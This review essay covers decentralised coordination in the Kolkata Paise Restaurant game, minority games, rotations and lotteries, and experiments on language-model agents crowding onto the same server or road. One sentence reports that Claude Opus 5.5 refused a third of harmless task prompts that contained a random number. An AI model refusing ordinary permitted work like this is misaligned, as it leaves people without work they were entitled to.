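More general learning rules face a similar tradeoff. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) describes an "uncoupled" rule, in which each player reacts only to its own payoffs. Each player keeps a baseline action and is either content or discontent. A content player experiments with probability ε^c, where ε is small and c is at least the number of players, and otherwise repeats its baseline. The rule is designed to maximise total welfare, and the paper analyses where play settles as ε shrinks towards zero. But with ten players and ε = 0.1, a content player would experiment at most once in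 ten billion rounds on average. The paper then studies what happens when one player departs from the rule.

Simpler learners often settle down without such guarantees. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (2025) simulated queues that learn where to send their jobs using "no-regret" rules, which in the long run do about as well as the best fixed choice would have. Play settled near a Nash equilibrium in every configuration tested, though theory does not guarantee this. In KPR, settling near a Nash equilibrium would be only modestly reassuring, because everyone choosing at random is also a Nash equilibrium.

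### Learning from one's own record

Some rules use even less information than the size of yesterday's crowd. In Chakrabarti and Ghosh's model, clients know only whether servers accepted their own past requests. Under the simplest rule, a client chooses servers at random until one accepts a job, then sends every later job to that server. With 1,000 clients and 1,000 servers, f reached about 0.80 within a few rounds, and an approximate proof puts the limit between 0.79 and 0.81.

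The rule falls short of 1 because two clients can become loyal to the same server in different rounds and then compete for it forever, each getting through only half the time. The greedy version of the crowd-avoiding rule looks almost identical, but it lets an agent leave after losing a draw. The difference in fairness is also large. A fifth of the servers are idle, so up to two fifths of the clients may be sharing a server permanently, while the rest always get through.

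Chakrabarti and Ghosh also tried gradual learning. After a success, a client becomes somewhat more likely to choose the same server again, and after a refusal it becomes less likely to. This gave higher utilisation than immediate loyalty in the long run, although the simulations ran for 100,000 rounds. When clients learned only from their successes, utilisation ranged from 0.63 with no learning to about 0.80 with very strong learning.

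Imitation didn't help. Chakrabarti and Ghosh proved that, under fairly general conditions, clients who only copy or average one another's probabilities all end up choosing every server with equal probability, and f returns to 0.63.

They also mixed learners with clients who always chose at random. The random clients lowered the overall f, but in every mixture the learners did better than the average. This matters for the argument from individual choice because an agent has a reason to start learning even if others don't, and nobody has to enforce it.

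Kastampolidou, Papalitsas and Andronikos, in *DKPRG or how to succeed in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant game*, change the rules of the game instead. In their version, restaurants are spread over the city, and a labourer who finds one taken can try others nearby before the break ends. Each labourer plans their own route with methods developed for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. The paper's formulas give an f of 0.85 to 0.95 on the first day, rising rapidly to 1 after that.

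This is a large improvement, but it drops the limit of one restaurant per lunch break, which made the original problem hard. It may also take a lot of walking. If every retry were blind, a second attempt would raise f from 0.63 to about 0.75 on the first day, and passing 0.85 would take five attempts.

### When some restaurants are better

Everything so far assumes that all restaurants are equally good. Learning is harder when restaurants are ranked, because agents who know which ones are best tend to go to the same ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues tested several rules with 1,000 agents over a million days, and checked most of the results by calculation.

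| What each agent does | f |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random, ignoring the ranking | 0.63 |
| Chooses better restaurants with proportionally higher probability | 0.58 |
| Chooses at random among restaurants that nobody visited yesterday | 0.46 |
| After eating, goes to the best restaurant; after failing there, tries another at random | 0.43 |
| After eating, tries a better restaurant; after going hungry, tries the same one or a worse one | 0.50 |
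| After eating, returns once and then tries the best; after going hungry, tries one that was empty yesterday | 0.77 |

Most of these rules do worse than ignoring both the ranking and the past. Trying for the best restaurant after every success is especially wasteful, because everyone who ate yesterday goes to the same restaurant. The third rule doesn't use the ranking, but it still fails because all 1,000 agents avoid the same restaurants, crowd into the remaining half or so, and abandon those the next day. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that language-model agents that share the same evidence can also all choose the same option.

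The rule that reaches 0.77 does better because successful agents stay with their restaurant for a day, so there is less competition for some restaurants. Ghosh and colleagues also give rules under which agents eventually rotate through all the restaurants, but those rely on everyone following a common convention.

Out-of-date information can even be an advantage. Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated 101 options with between 21 and 151 agents per option, where each agent could use only two options. They compared agents who knew the current crowd at their other option with agents who remembered only how crowded it was when they were last there. The second group spread out more evenly because their memories dated from different days, so they didn't all move to the same uncrowded option.

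The agents also took much longer to settle, and their settling time grew slightly faster than the number of agents per option. Once they stopped switching, some were left in the more crowded of their two options because they remembered the other as worse, although it no longer was. Such learners would also miss an improvement at an option they had stopped visiting, which weakens the claim that independent agents adapt to change.

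### Whether agents would learn this way

In most of these simulations, the researchers choose one rule for all the agents to follow. Sinha and Chakrabarti describe their strategies as "mutually agreed", which involves much more coordination than each agent deciding for itself. So, as with a coordinator's instruction, we can ask whether an agent would do better by ignoring the learning rule.

An agent can gain by breaking the crowd-avoiding rule. Once f has settled near 0.80, an agent from a crowd of two has about a 69% chance of eating tomorrow if it goes back and about 57% if it goes elsewhere, so it should always go back and let the other agent move. But if every agent did this, nobody would move, and f would stay at 0.63. The rule works only if agents move more often than is in their own interest.

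The greedy rule does better in this respect. A loser who returns to the same restaurant competes with yesterday's winner and has at most an even chance of eating. Its chances elsewhere are about the same, with a small extra chance of finding an empty restaurant. Losers therefore have a slight incentive to switch every time, and if they did, the last restaurant would fill in about 1.6N days instead of 3.3N.

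There is little evidence on what people actually do. Sharma and colleagues ran a KPR experiment with human subjects who were paid according to their results. In the data they had collected by 2017, neither information about past rounds nor experience of the game raised utilisation significantly. Some subjects changed restaurant constantly, some a few times, and some never. Subjects who had just gone from failure to success were significantly less likely to switch, so they tended to stay where they had won, as the greedy rule requires.

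## The case for a shared rule without a coordinator

Learning agents rarely fill every place, and Polenakis and colleagues write that perfect coordination "remains elusive" for them. A coordinator can fill every place at once, but only by telling agents where to go. Supporters of a shared rule hope to avoid both problems. If all agents follow the same rule and see the same public information, each can work out where to go, and the result can match a central assignment.

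Identical agents who follow the same rule tend to go to the same place, so they need something to tell them apart, usually chance. They first choose at random, and the rule then turns the accidental differences between them into a lasting arrangement.

### Rotating without orders

Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, give such a rule for KPR with ranked restaurants. An agent who ate yesterday moves one step up the ranking today, except that whoever ate at the best restaurant goes to the worst. An agent who went hungry picks at random one of the restaurants nobody visited yesterday and goes to the restaurant ranked just above it.

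Suppose that Amal and Bina both go to restaurant 1, Chitra goes to 3 and Dipak to 4. Restaurant 1 serves only Amal, and restaurant 2 is empty. The next day Chitra moves up to 2, Dipak moves up to 3, and Amal goes down to 4. Bina picks the empty restaurant, 2, as her starting point and moves up from there to 1. All four now have a restaurant to themselves, and they rotate from then on.

Agents who ate never collide with one another, because they all move by the same step. There are exactly as many vacancies as hungry agents, who compete only among themselves. The hungry agents find places as quickly as they would if all restaurants were equally good and they chose among yesterday's empty ones. Dhar and colleagues put the time to reach full rotation at order log N. The agents end up following the coordinator's rotation in the opposite direction, and they need only the ranking and a list of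 yesterday's empty restaurants.

An agent due to move from the best restaurant to the worst may prefer to stay put. To prevent this, Dhar and colleagues add a priority rule: if two customers arrive at a restaurant, it serves the one who ate at the restaurant ranked just below it the day before. A cheat then gets nothing at any restaurant where the customer whose turn it is shows up, and nobody has to collect fines. But each restaurant must know where its customers ate yesterday, perhaps from a receipt, so the restaurants take over some of the enforcement.

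Agents can also set up a rotation with much less information. In Dhar and colleagues' version of the minority game, agents choose between restaurants A and B and see only how many went to each. With 2,001 agents, at most 1,000 can be in the smaller group and win. If 980 went to A and 1,021 to B, everyone at A stays, and each agent at B switches with a probability of about 2%, so about 20 move. The number who move will be off by four or five, the next day's error will be about two, and the groups soon reach the ideal split. The agents can also calculate the exact probability at which nobody in the larger group gains by ignoring the rule.

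The ideal split is efficient but unfair, because the same 1,000 agents win every day if nobody moves. Dhar and colleagues found no switching probabilities that make cheating pointless for both groups at this stage. They suggest keeping the split for a number of days and then reshuffling everyone.

Rajpal and Dhar (2018), in *Achieving perfect coordination amongst agents in the co-action minority game*, replace the reshuffle with a rota. Agents still see only past attendance, but they use it to give themselves numbers. With 11 agents, the procedure goes as follows:

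1. The agents reach a split of five at A and six at B. The five all take the number 0 and stay where they are.
2. Each of the six tosses a coin and moves to A on heads. Suppose that three move. The attendance figures show this to everyone, so all agents know that the three movers will share the numbers 1 to 3 and the other three will share 4 to 6.
3. The three movers toss again. If one switches restaurant, it takes the number 1. The other two toss until they separate, and take 2 and 3.
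4. The last three do the same for 4, 5 and 6.

The agents then follow an 11-day cycle. Those numbered 0 always go to A. Agent 1 goes to B except on day 1, agent 2 except on day 3, agent 3 except on day 5, and so on. On even days A has five customers, who win. On odd days one of the other agents joins them at A, and the five left at B win. Everyone wins on five days out of 11, the most that all can win equally.

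Numbering two agents takes two days on average, because each pair of tosses has an even chance of separating them. For n agents, Rajpal and Dhar write the average time as one day plus the time needed for the two subgroups that the first toss creates. This average grows in proportion to n. It is a little under eight days for six agents, and about N/ln 2, or 1.44N, days in a game of 2N + 1 agents.

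With 1,001 agents, that comes to about 720 days, and the gain is small because random choice already produces about 488 winners a day out of a maximum of 500. Rajpal and Dhar accept that the scheme suits only agents who look at least that far ahead. The gain is much larger in KPR, where rotation raises f from 0.63 to 1. Rajpal and Dhar point out that a rotation there also amounts to giving each agent a number.

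Two agents may gain by leaving a rotation together even when no agent would gain by leaving alone. Suppose there are three agents, of whom one can win each day. If two of them always go to opposite restaurants, the third is always in the majority, and the pair share all the wins, averaging 1/2 a day each instead of 1/3. Two agents could fall into this pattern by accident, without knowing each other's identity. Rajpal and Dhar argue that rational agents prefer a certain 1/3 to the risk of being the one left out. That preference depends on disliking risk, because an agent with an equal chance of being any of the three would also expect 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 from such a coalition. Once two agents have formed a coalition, they have no selfish reason to return to the rotation.

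### Coordinating on a common signal

Agents can also coordinate using a signal they all observe, even one unrelated to the game. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) begins with two radio devices that share one channel. A device that transmits alone gets 1 and a quiet device gets 0. If both transmit, each loses c, which represents the wasted energy.

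| | Device 2 stays quiet | Device 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **Device 1 stays quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Device 1 transmits** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one device always transmits and the other never does, which wastes nothing but is unfair. In the third, each device transmits with probability 1/(1 + c). Both do equally well, but collisions and silences cancel the whole gain, so each gets 0 on average.

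Suppose both devices see the same coin toss, and device 1 transmits on heads and device 2 on tails. Each gets 1/2 on average. On heads, device 2 would lose c by transmitting and device 1 would give up 1 by staying quiet, so neither gains by deviating. The same holds on tails with the roles reversed. Robert Aumann named this a correlated equilibrium in 1974. In general, some process draws a combination of actions with known probabilities, and each agent learns only its own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no agent, knowing its action, expects to do better by switching while the others follow theirs.

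A process that recommends actions has to be designed around the game, which brings back something like a coordinator. Cigler and Faltings therefore use what they call a "stupid" signal and "smart" agents. The signal is a whole number that keeps changing among K possible values. It could come from a shared clock or the decimals of a share price. The agents learn what to do for each value:

1. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for every signal value. At the start, each entry is a channel chosen at random.
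2. When a value comes up, the agent looks at its entry. If the entry is a channel, the agent transmits there. If it is blank, the agent stays quiet and listens to a random channel.
3. After a successful transmission, the agent keeps the entry. After a collision, it blanks the entry with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. An agent that listens to a channel and finds it free writes that channel into the table.

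With one channel, one signal value and p = 1/2, a crowd of 64 devices halves at each collision, so about six collisions reduce it to one. That device then keeps the channel permanently, because the others always find it busy when they listen. Sometimes the last few devices all drop out together, so the channel goes silent and everyone starts again, but the chance of ending with exactly one device is always greater than 1 − p. The expected time for N devices grows only as log N. For C channels and K signal values, Cigler and Faltings prove an upper limit of order K log K × C × (C + log N) when p is fixed. Game theorists count this as fast because it is polynomial.

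Once the tables have settled, every channel carries one message in every round. How evenly the devices share the channels depends on K, the number of signal values. With 64 devices, 32 channels and K = 1, the same 32 devices transmit in every round and the others never do. With more signal values, the devices in effect hold a separate lottery for each value, and each device has a C/N chance of winning each one, so their shares tend to even out as K grows.

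Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, the square of the average share divided by the average of the squared shares. It equals 1 when all shares are equal, and here its value is CK/(CK + N − C) for N devices, C channels and K signal values. For 64 devices and 32 channels, it is 0.50 with one signal value, 0.67 with two, 0.92 with 12 and 0.95 with 20. With only one channel, 64 devices would need about 1,200 signal values to reach 0.95. Adding signal values also lengthens the settling time, which rose roughly in proportion to K in simulations.

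The scheme tolerates some errors. In simulations with 32 devices, throughput fell sharply only when a device misread the signal about one time in ten, or got false reports about its transmissions about one time in a hundred. Sharing fairly with newcomers is harder. In simulations with a single channel, late arrivals that began by transmitting in every slot ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the earliest devices, while those that began cautiously got about a fifth as much. Cigler and Faltings also report that Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm on a real wireless network in 2011, where it carried two to three times as much traffic as slotted ALOHA.

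Like the crowd-avoiding learners, these agents have to give way more often than is in their own interest. A device that never blanks an entry will eventually drive the others off. Cigler and Faltings call this the "bully" strategy and assume in this paper that agents are willing to cooperate. *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2018) adds a monitor that records who has used each channel and punishes anyone who exceeds a quota, for instance by refusing to relay their messages. The number of signal values is N/C, rounded up, and each agent may succeed on only one of them. With 64 devices and 32 channels, there are two values and every device gets exactly one, a Jain index of 1. Danassis and Faltings prove that giving way is then very nearly in each agent's own interest. The monitor counts successes but doesn't plan anything or need to know what the agents want.

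Some fishing communities have long used a lottery as their signal. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, models the practice with two boats and two sites worth 8 and 6, where boats at the same site split the catch. If the boats choose independently, each gets about 5.1 on average in the symmetric equilibrium. If they toss a coin for the better site, each gets 7 on average, and the loser has no reason to follow the winner because half of 8 is less than 6. If the sites are worth 14 and 6, the loser gains by following the winner because half of 14 is more than 6, so the lottery is no longer self-enforcing. The same threshold, where the better option is worth twice the worse one, decides whether agents in KPR obey a one-day assignment.

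In the fisheries that Kaivanto studied, the best sites yielded more than twice as much as the worst, so something had to keep fishers from taking better sites than the ones assigned to them by lottery. The sites were small and close to shore, and fishers spotted an intruder at once as they worked. In some fisheries, including Alanya in Turkey, the lottery decided only where each boat started, and the boats then rotated. A boat that refused to leave the best site therefore took a different neighbour's turn every day.

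### Taking turns when places are short

If there are more agents than places, some agents must lose in every round, and a shared rule has to determine which ones. *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) studies this in a game with the harsher kind of crowding, where players choose chairs at the same moment and only those alone on a chair win. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction. Everyone has to choose, so with five players and four chairs, at least two must share. At most three can win, which makes the best possible average win rate 60%.

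Santos-Lang and Homan give the example of a game after three rounds. Players have chosen chair B twice, D three times, C four times and A six times, which ranks the chairs from least to most popular. Santos-Lang and Homan rank the players by "debt", an account of the favours that winners owe to losers, which in this example gives the same order as the number of wins. The table shows where each player goes next under two rules.

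| Player | Wins so far | Chair under the caste rule | Chair under turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | B | B |
| 3 | 2 | D | B |
| 1 | 1 | C | D |
| 2 | 0 | A | C |
| 4 | 0 | A | A |

Under the caste rule, the highest-ranked player takes the least popular chair, the next player takes the next chair, and the players left at the bottom crowd onto the last one. Players 5, 3 and 1 win, so they stay on top and win every later round. Turn-taking starts with the lowest-ranked player, who takes the most popular chair, and the players left at the top crowd together and lose. Players 4, 2 and 1 win this round and move up the ranking. In the long run, everyone wins 60% of the time.

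Caste and turn-taking both fill as many chairs as possible, but Santos-Lang and Homan argue that intelligent players would end up taking turns. The lowest-ranked caste player does worse than everyone else, and therefore worse than average. That player would do better if everyone took turns, because they would then get the best average the game allows. Once that player switches to turn-taking, the same reasoning applies to the next-lowest caste player, and so on until no caste players are left.

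The proof gives the average under turn-taking as m/n, for m chairs and n players, which is 80% here. The correct average is (m − 1)/n, or 60%. The argument still works with this correction made throughout.

A more serious gap is that the argument compares a world where nobody converts with one where everybody does. The two players at the bottom of a caste system gain nothing by converting alone. If player 4 starts taking turns, the rule still sends that player to chair A, where player 2 is also sitting. If both convert, player 4 gets chair A alone and wins at once, while player 2 collides with player 1 on chair C. Santos-Lang and Homan acknowledge that leaving the caste rule looks disadvantageous for each player while the others keep to it. They assume in their induction that the remaining caste players will follow the one who converts. They show that players at the bottom have good reason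 to organise a change, but not that the change will happen.

The theorem also allows only two strategies, and Santos-Lang and Homan describe a third that can beat turn-taking. Four of the five players could privately agree to rotate, with one of them always sitting on the fifth player's chair. The other three win, so each conspirator wins 75% of the time and the victim never does. Santos-Lang and Homan call this "gaslighting", since the victim comes to look like a player who can't learn the game. Turn-taking does better, at 80%, only if every surplus player can and does sit out the round, so that all four chairs produce a winner. Without that option, the conspiracy does better than turn-taking whenever the players only slightly outnumber the chairs. With four chairs, its advantage disappears at six players.

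Santos-Lang and Homan also tried the game on five language models available in early 2025, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and judged that all of them failed.

### Joining a club

The rules above work best when everybody follows them, so it matters whether agents would adopt one voluntarily. The dining clubs that Harlalka and colleagues studied are relevant because agents can choose whether to join.

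The incentive to join grows as the club grows. If a share β of the city belongs, the number of outsiders at a member's restaurant averages 1 − β, and the member eats with probability (1 − e^(β−1))/(1 − β). When the club is very small, members eat on 63% of days, the same as outsiders. When four fifths of the city belong, members eat on 91% of days and outsiders on 56%. Once everyone has joined, nobody wants to leave, because a person who left would always end up at a member's restaurant and eat only half the time.

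Members can insure one another with a tax in food. Harlalka and colleagues show that the right rate is one minus the members' chance of eating. In a club with half the city, members eat on 79% of days, so each successful member gives up 21% of the meal. The pooled food is just enough to give every unsuccessful member 79% of a meal too. The tax doesn't change how much members eat on average or their decision to join, and it shrinks as the club grows.

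The fewer outsiders cheat, the smaller a club can be and still survive freeloading, so a club that grows faster than the cheating spreads can still take in the whole city. If freeloading takes over, the freeloaders have no food left to share, and f falls back to 0.63. Upkeep has a similar effect. When Harlalka and colleagues simulated clubs that kept 5% to 15% of members' food for upkeep, higher rates made it more likely that everyone would end up outside.

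Two clubs are less efficient than one, because each avoids collisions only among its own members. If each has half the city, members eat on 75% of days. If the split is 60 to 40, members of the larger club eat on 80% of days and members of the smaller on 70%, which draws people towards the larger. Harlalka and Griffin simulated this with 100 and 200 agents. Agents compared their record over 100 lunches with that of a randomly chosen agent, and changed clubs if the gap exceeded a fixed tolerance. One club took over when the tolerance was below about 18.5 percentage points, and both survived when it was higher.

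The takeover begins by chance, since two equal clubs offer the same odds. Over 100 lunches, the gap between two such agents typically varies by about six points, so a gap of 18.5 points is rare. With a lower tolerance, chance differences soon make one club slightly larger, and its advantage then reinforces itself. Sharing food reduces these differences, so when both clubs shared, a takeover needed a much lower tolerance. When only one club shared and nobody cheated, that club had a slight advantage at tolerances of 12 to 14 points, which Harlalka and Griffin can't fully explain. But the sharing club often collapsed if members of the other club took some of its food even 2.5% of the time.

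### Who supplies the rule

All these schemes assume that the agents already share a rule. Rajpal and Dhar ask whether they are "begging the question", and answer that rational agents would pick the most efficient strategy, and the simplest if several are equally efficient. They admit that this may not convince everyone. The argument is plausible for a simple game in which everyone wins only if all go to the same restaurant. The agents choose at random on the first day, then all go to whichever restaurant was fuller. It is much less plausible that 1,001 strangers would each think of the same numbering procedure, including which subgroup takes the lower numbers.

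The other schemes leave similar gaps. Dhar and colleagues say that agents would need "general shared values" to decide how long an unfair but efficient split should last. Players of MAD Chairs must use the same rankings and break ties the same way, so either a host publishes the rankings or one of the players emerges as a leader. Santos-Lang and Homan add that a fixed schedule would need a "government" to decide who wins first. The account of dining clubs explains why agents would join, but not how members divide up the restaurants. In the simulations, the program assigns each member a different one. Danassis and Faltings distinguish conventions that somebody designs in advance from those that emerge through repeated interaction, and count their own rule as designed. A critic could say that someone who designs a rule in advance dictates as much as a coordinator does.

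Agreeing to a rule is a separate choice from choosing a place each day, and the fishers of Alanya agreed to a rule that took away their daily choice. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes how, after years of conflict over the best sites, they met in a coffee house every September to list the sites and the boats. Those who wanted to take part endorsed the list and drew lots. From September to January each boat moved one site east every day, and from January they moved west. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, so three boats drew blanks and waited for their turn. On any day, a fisher had no more say over where to fish than a labourer under a coordinator.

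| Arrangement | Who decides on the rule | How an agent gets today's place |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated rotation | The coordinator | By instruction |
| Radio devices with a common signal | The designer | From a table that the device has learned |
| Alanya | The fishers, every September | From the lottery and the rotation |
| Crowd-avoiding learners | The researchers | By the agent's own random choice |

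Whether a shared rule escapes the charge of dictation depends on what the critic objects to. The Alanya system is an improvement for critics who worry that someone in charge could favour friends or change the order at will, because chance decided who started where, everybody could check the rotation, and the participants reconsidered the list each year. For critics who think people should be free to choose their own lunch, a rotation is as restrictive when people have agreed to it as when someone imposes it on them. Simulated learners, by contrast, pick their own restaurants but follow a rule that somebody else wrote.

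An agreed rule can also disadvantage people who don't accept it. Fishers at Alanya who did not endorse the list could still fish, but not at the best sites during the season. Those who broke the rotation faced social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence. Whether the rule has authority over people who never accepted it is a separate question, but the fishers who took part had at least been asked. With radio devices there is no such agreement, because the designer sets the rule before they are switched on.

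## Whether AI agents spread out without being told

A radio device can only follow the rule its designer gave it. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a plain-language description of its situation and decides for itself. It might work out that a place is about to fill up, or that tossing a coin would be better than making the obvious choice, and so close the gap without a coordinator or a written convention. The five models that Santos-Lang and Homan tested on MAD Chairs in early 2025 didn't do this, but newer models are much more capable.

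### Nine jobs and two servers

The most detailed test is in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, by Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari. Sixteen agents, all copies of one model, each have a computing job to finish on one of two servers, A and B. In each of four rounds, an agent sends its job to A, sends it to B or waits. A server with too many requests accepts as many as it can by lottery and rejects the rest, like a KPR restaurant with several plates. B can finish two jobs a round. A is down for the first two rounds and can finish six a round after that. The agents see a status report that is two rounds old, so it still lists A as down in the last two rounds, when A is working.

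The agents first have to discover that A is back. Ezaki and colleagues tested 12 agents that had only ever tried B, at a point when A had just recovered. In a total of 1,152 decisions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never chose A. The researchers then added a 69-word note, the "recovery description", saying that A might start out unavailable, recover once and stay available. With one layout of the status report, Haiku then tried A in 99% of decisions and Luna in 58%. With a more compact layout of the same figures, almost no agents of either model tried A.

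To study what happens after the discovery, the researchers scripted the first three rounds. By then seven jobs were done, one of them at A, and nine agents had one round left. Some groups then saw a record showing that A had just served a request. Eight of the nine remaining jobs could still finish, six at A and two at B, if the agents sent either seven requests to A and two to B, or six to A and three to B.

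Haiku agents that had both the recovery description and the success record sent all nine requests to A in each of the 24 groups. Six of the nine jobs finished each time, and B went unused. The record still helped, because without it Haiku sent only a quarter of its requests to A, and 30% of the original 16 jobs missed the deadline instead of 19%. But the result isn't an equilibrium, because an agent has a 6/9 chance of finishing at A alongside the eight others and would be certain to finish if it switched to B.

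### Same prompt, same odds

None of the agents could see what the others were choosing, so they couldn't copy each other. A language model turns its prompt (the text it reads) into probabilities for what it will write next, and a program draws from those probabilities. Nine copies with the same prompt have the same probabilities, so if the model gives A a 99% chance, nearly all nine will choose A.

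To check this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues confirmed that the prompts within each condition were identical. They also estimated the probabilities from 11 groups and used them to predict how many jobs a twelfth would finish, assuming its members chose independently. Where choices varied at all, the predictions were off by an average of 0.056 of a job.

Agents given identical prompts have the same odds of choosing each option, but they tend to make the same choice only when those odds strongly favor one option. With the compact layout, Luna sent 74% of its requests to A, and its groups finished 7.33 jobs on average. With the other layout, it sent 98% to A, and its groups finished 6.17. Both layouts contained the same facts, so Luna's good result seems to have been luck rather than planning.

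If nine identical agents choose independently in a single round, they do best when each picks A with a probability of about 0.74, which yields 7.40 jobs on average. Even then, six or seven of them go to A only about 54% of the time. A more capable model can't exceed this limit by reasoning better, because every copy reaches a given conclusion with the same probability. Better reasoning could in principle take Haiku's groups from 6 jobs to 7.40, but reaching 8 requires something that differs between the agents.

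In practice, the models didn't reach 7.40 either. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the final round with five models. Haiku, Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and finished about six jobs, even though Sol and Opus had a moderate allowance for reasoning before answering. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 68% of its requests to the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs.

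Not knowing how many rivals they had doesn't seem to explain the agents' choices. When the researchers told them that nine were still active, Haiku still chose A every time. Luna became more likely to choose A in one layout and less likely in the other, and the two effects cancelled out.

Crowding onto A does no harm when A alone can finish every job, as it can if only six jobs are left or the agents get a second round. Haiku still sent every request to A in these variants and lost nothing. When A could handle only three jobs, the success record raised the share of Luna's requests going to A from 36% to 91%, and the number of finished jobs fell from 4.71 to 3.75.

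### A number of one's own

Ezaki and colleagues then tested giving agents a random number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. They compared three conditions to find out whether the number itself mattered or only the differences between agents. In the first, agents got no number. In the second, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the third, each got a different one. The second and third conditions used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. The table shows the average number of jobs finished in the last round, out of a possible eight.

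| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini improved a great deal when each agent had a different number. Sol sent about the same share of requests to A either way (160 of 216 with common numbers and 158 with different ones). With common numbers, its requests to B all came from seven groups that mostly chose B, while with different numbers they were spread across the groups, with fewer than three per group on average. In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it about two thirds of the time when the number was higher, a rule nobody had suggested. When all nine agents shared a number, they applied the same rule to it and mostly made the same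 choice, which is why a common number was worse for Sol than none.

Haiku did not use the numbers, and Luna barely did. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number, so its result is hard to interpret. Haiku spread out only when it also got an instruction. One version sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and let the rest choose, which raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33. The same instruction lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of its agents who could choose also went to B. A stricter version also sent the remaining agents to A. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs, short of eight because how many agents draw a number below 0.22 varies from group to group.

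Agents who share scarce places therefore need to know which places are open, which the models learned from the success record. They also need a way to end up in different places, and a fact that everyone learns at the same moment can't provide that. The private number carried no information about the servers, yet it improved the results of two of the models by more than a whole job. The common signal that Cigler and Faltings gave their radio devices worked only because the devices' random tables already differed.

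### Thinking about what the others will do

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that agents can make crowding worse by trying to anticipate it. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads on each of 60 simulated days. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everybody used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. If each agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

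| What the agents read each morning | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| Only their own recent trips | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers were expected to follow it | 95 minutes |

With no report, almost all the agents switched roads together every morning. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road, and the reasons they gave suggest they expected the others to switch. At a typical split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and would have taken 26 by switching alone. All ten groups were still stuck in this pattern when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

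Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, where the unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. Agents who saw the travel times tended to crowd onto the quieter road, while those who were warned stayed away from it, so a mixture of the two roughly balanced the roads. The difference in instructions served the same purpose here as the private numbers.

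Extra reasoning had inconsistent effects. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before it answered, the warned groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes instead of 92. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning at its default level, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became more wary of the tip after the warning, but they never settled on one road, and their trips lengthened by only three and five minutes. All the prompts, including those without a warning, asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing that other wording would not.

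People did better when Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 of them to play in twelve groups of 20. The groups averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, the same as coin tossing would give. They seem to have spread out because their habits differed. Some people nearly always took the road that had been quieter, others nearly always avoided it, and each tended to keep the same habit throughout. These differences are a plausible explanation for the balance, but the experiment can't show that they caused it.

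In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Anyone who had sent an agent to drive for them would have been worse off than those who drove themselves.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives a general reason why prediction helps so little among copies. An agent that predicts an identical agent learns only that the other is just as uncertain about which of several equally good options to take. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, agents that acted only on what they all saw went to the same station, and none of them prepared the ingredients it needed. The paper proposes that agents derive a division of labour from the scene at each step instead of guessing about each other, which requires something in the scene that distinguishes them.

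### Two copies, or two models

Simpler games suggest that copies of a model match each other's choices well but have trouble choosing differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked pairs of players to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. When pairs were rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When they were rewarded for differing, the copies matched 27% of the time and the people 4%. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same obscure answer.

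Pairing different models reduced the number of matching answers, and so did giving each copy a different persona. Having a model write a long list of answers and pick one at random also helped. So did raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, but people were still better at giving different answers, even when the temperature was set to extremes.

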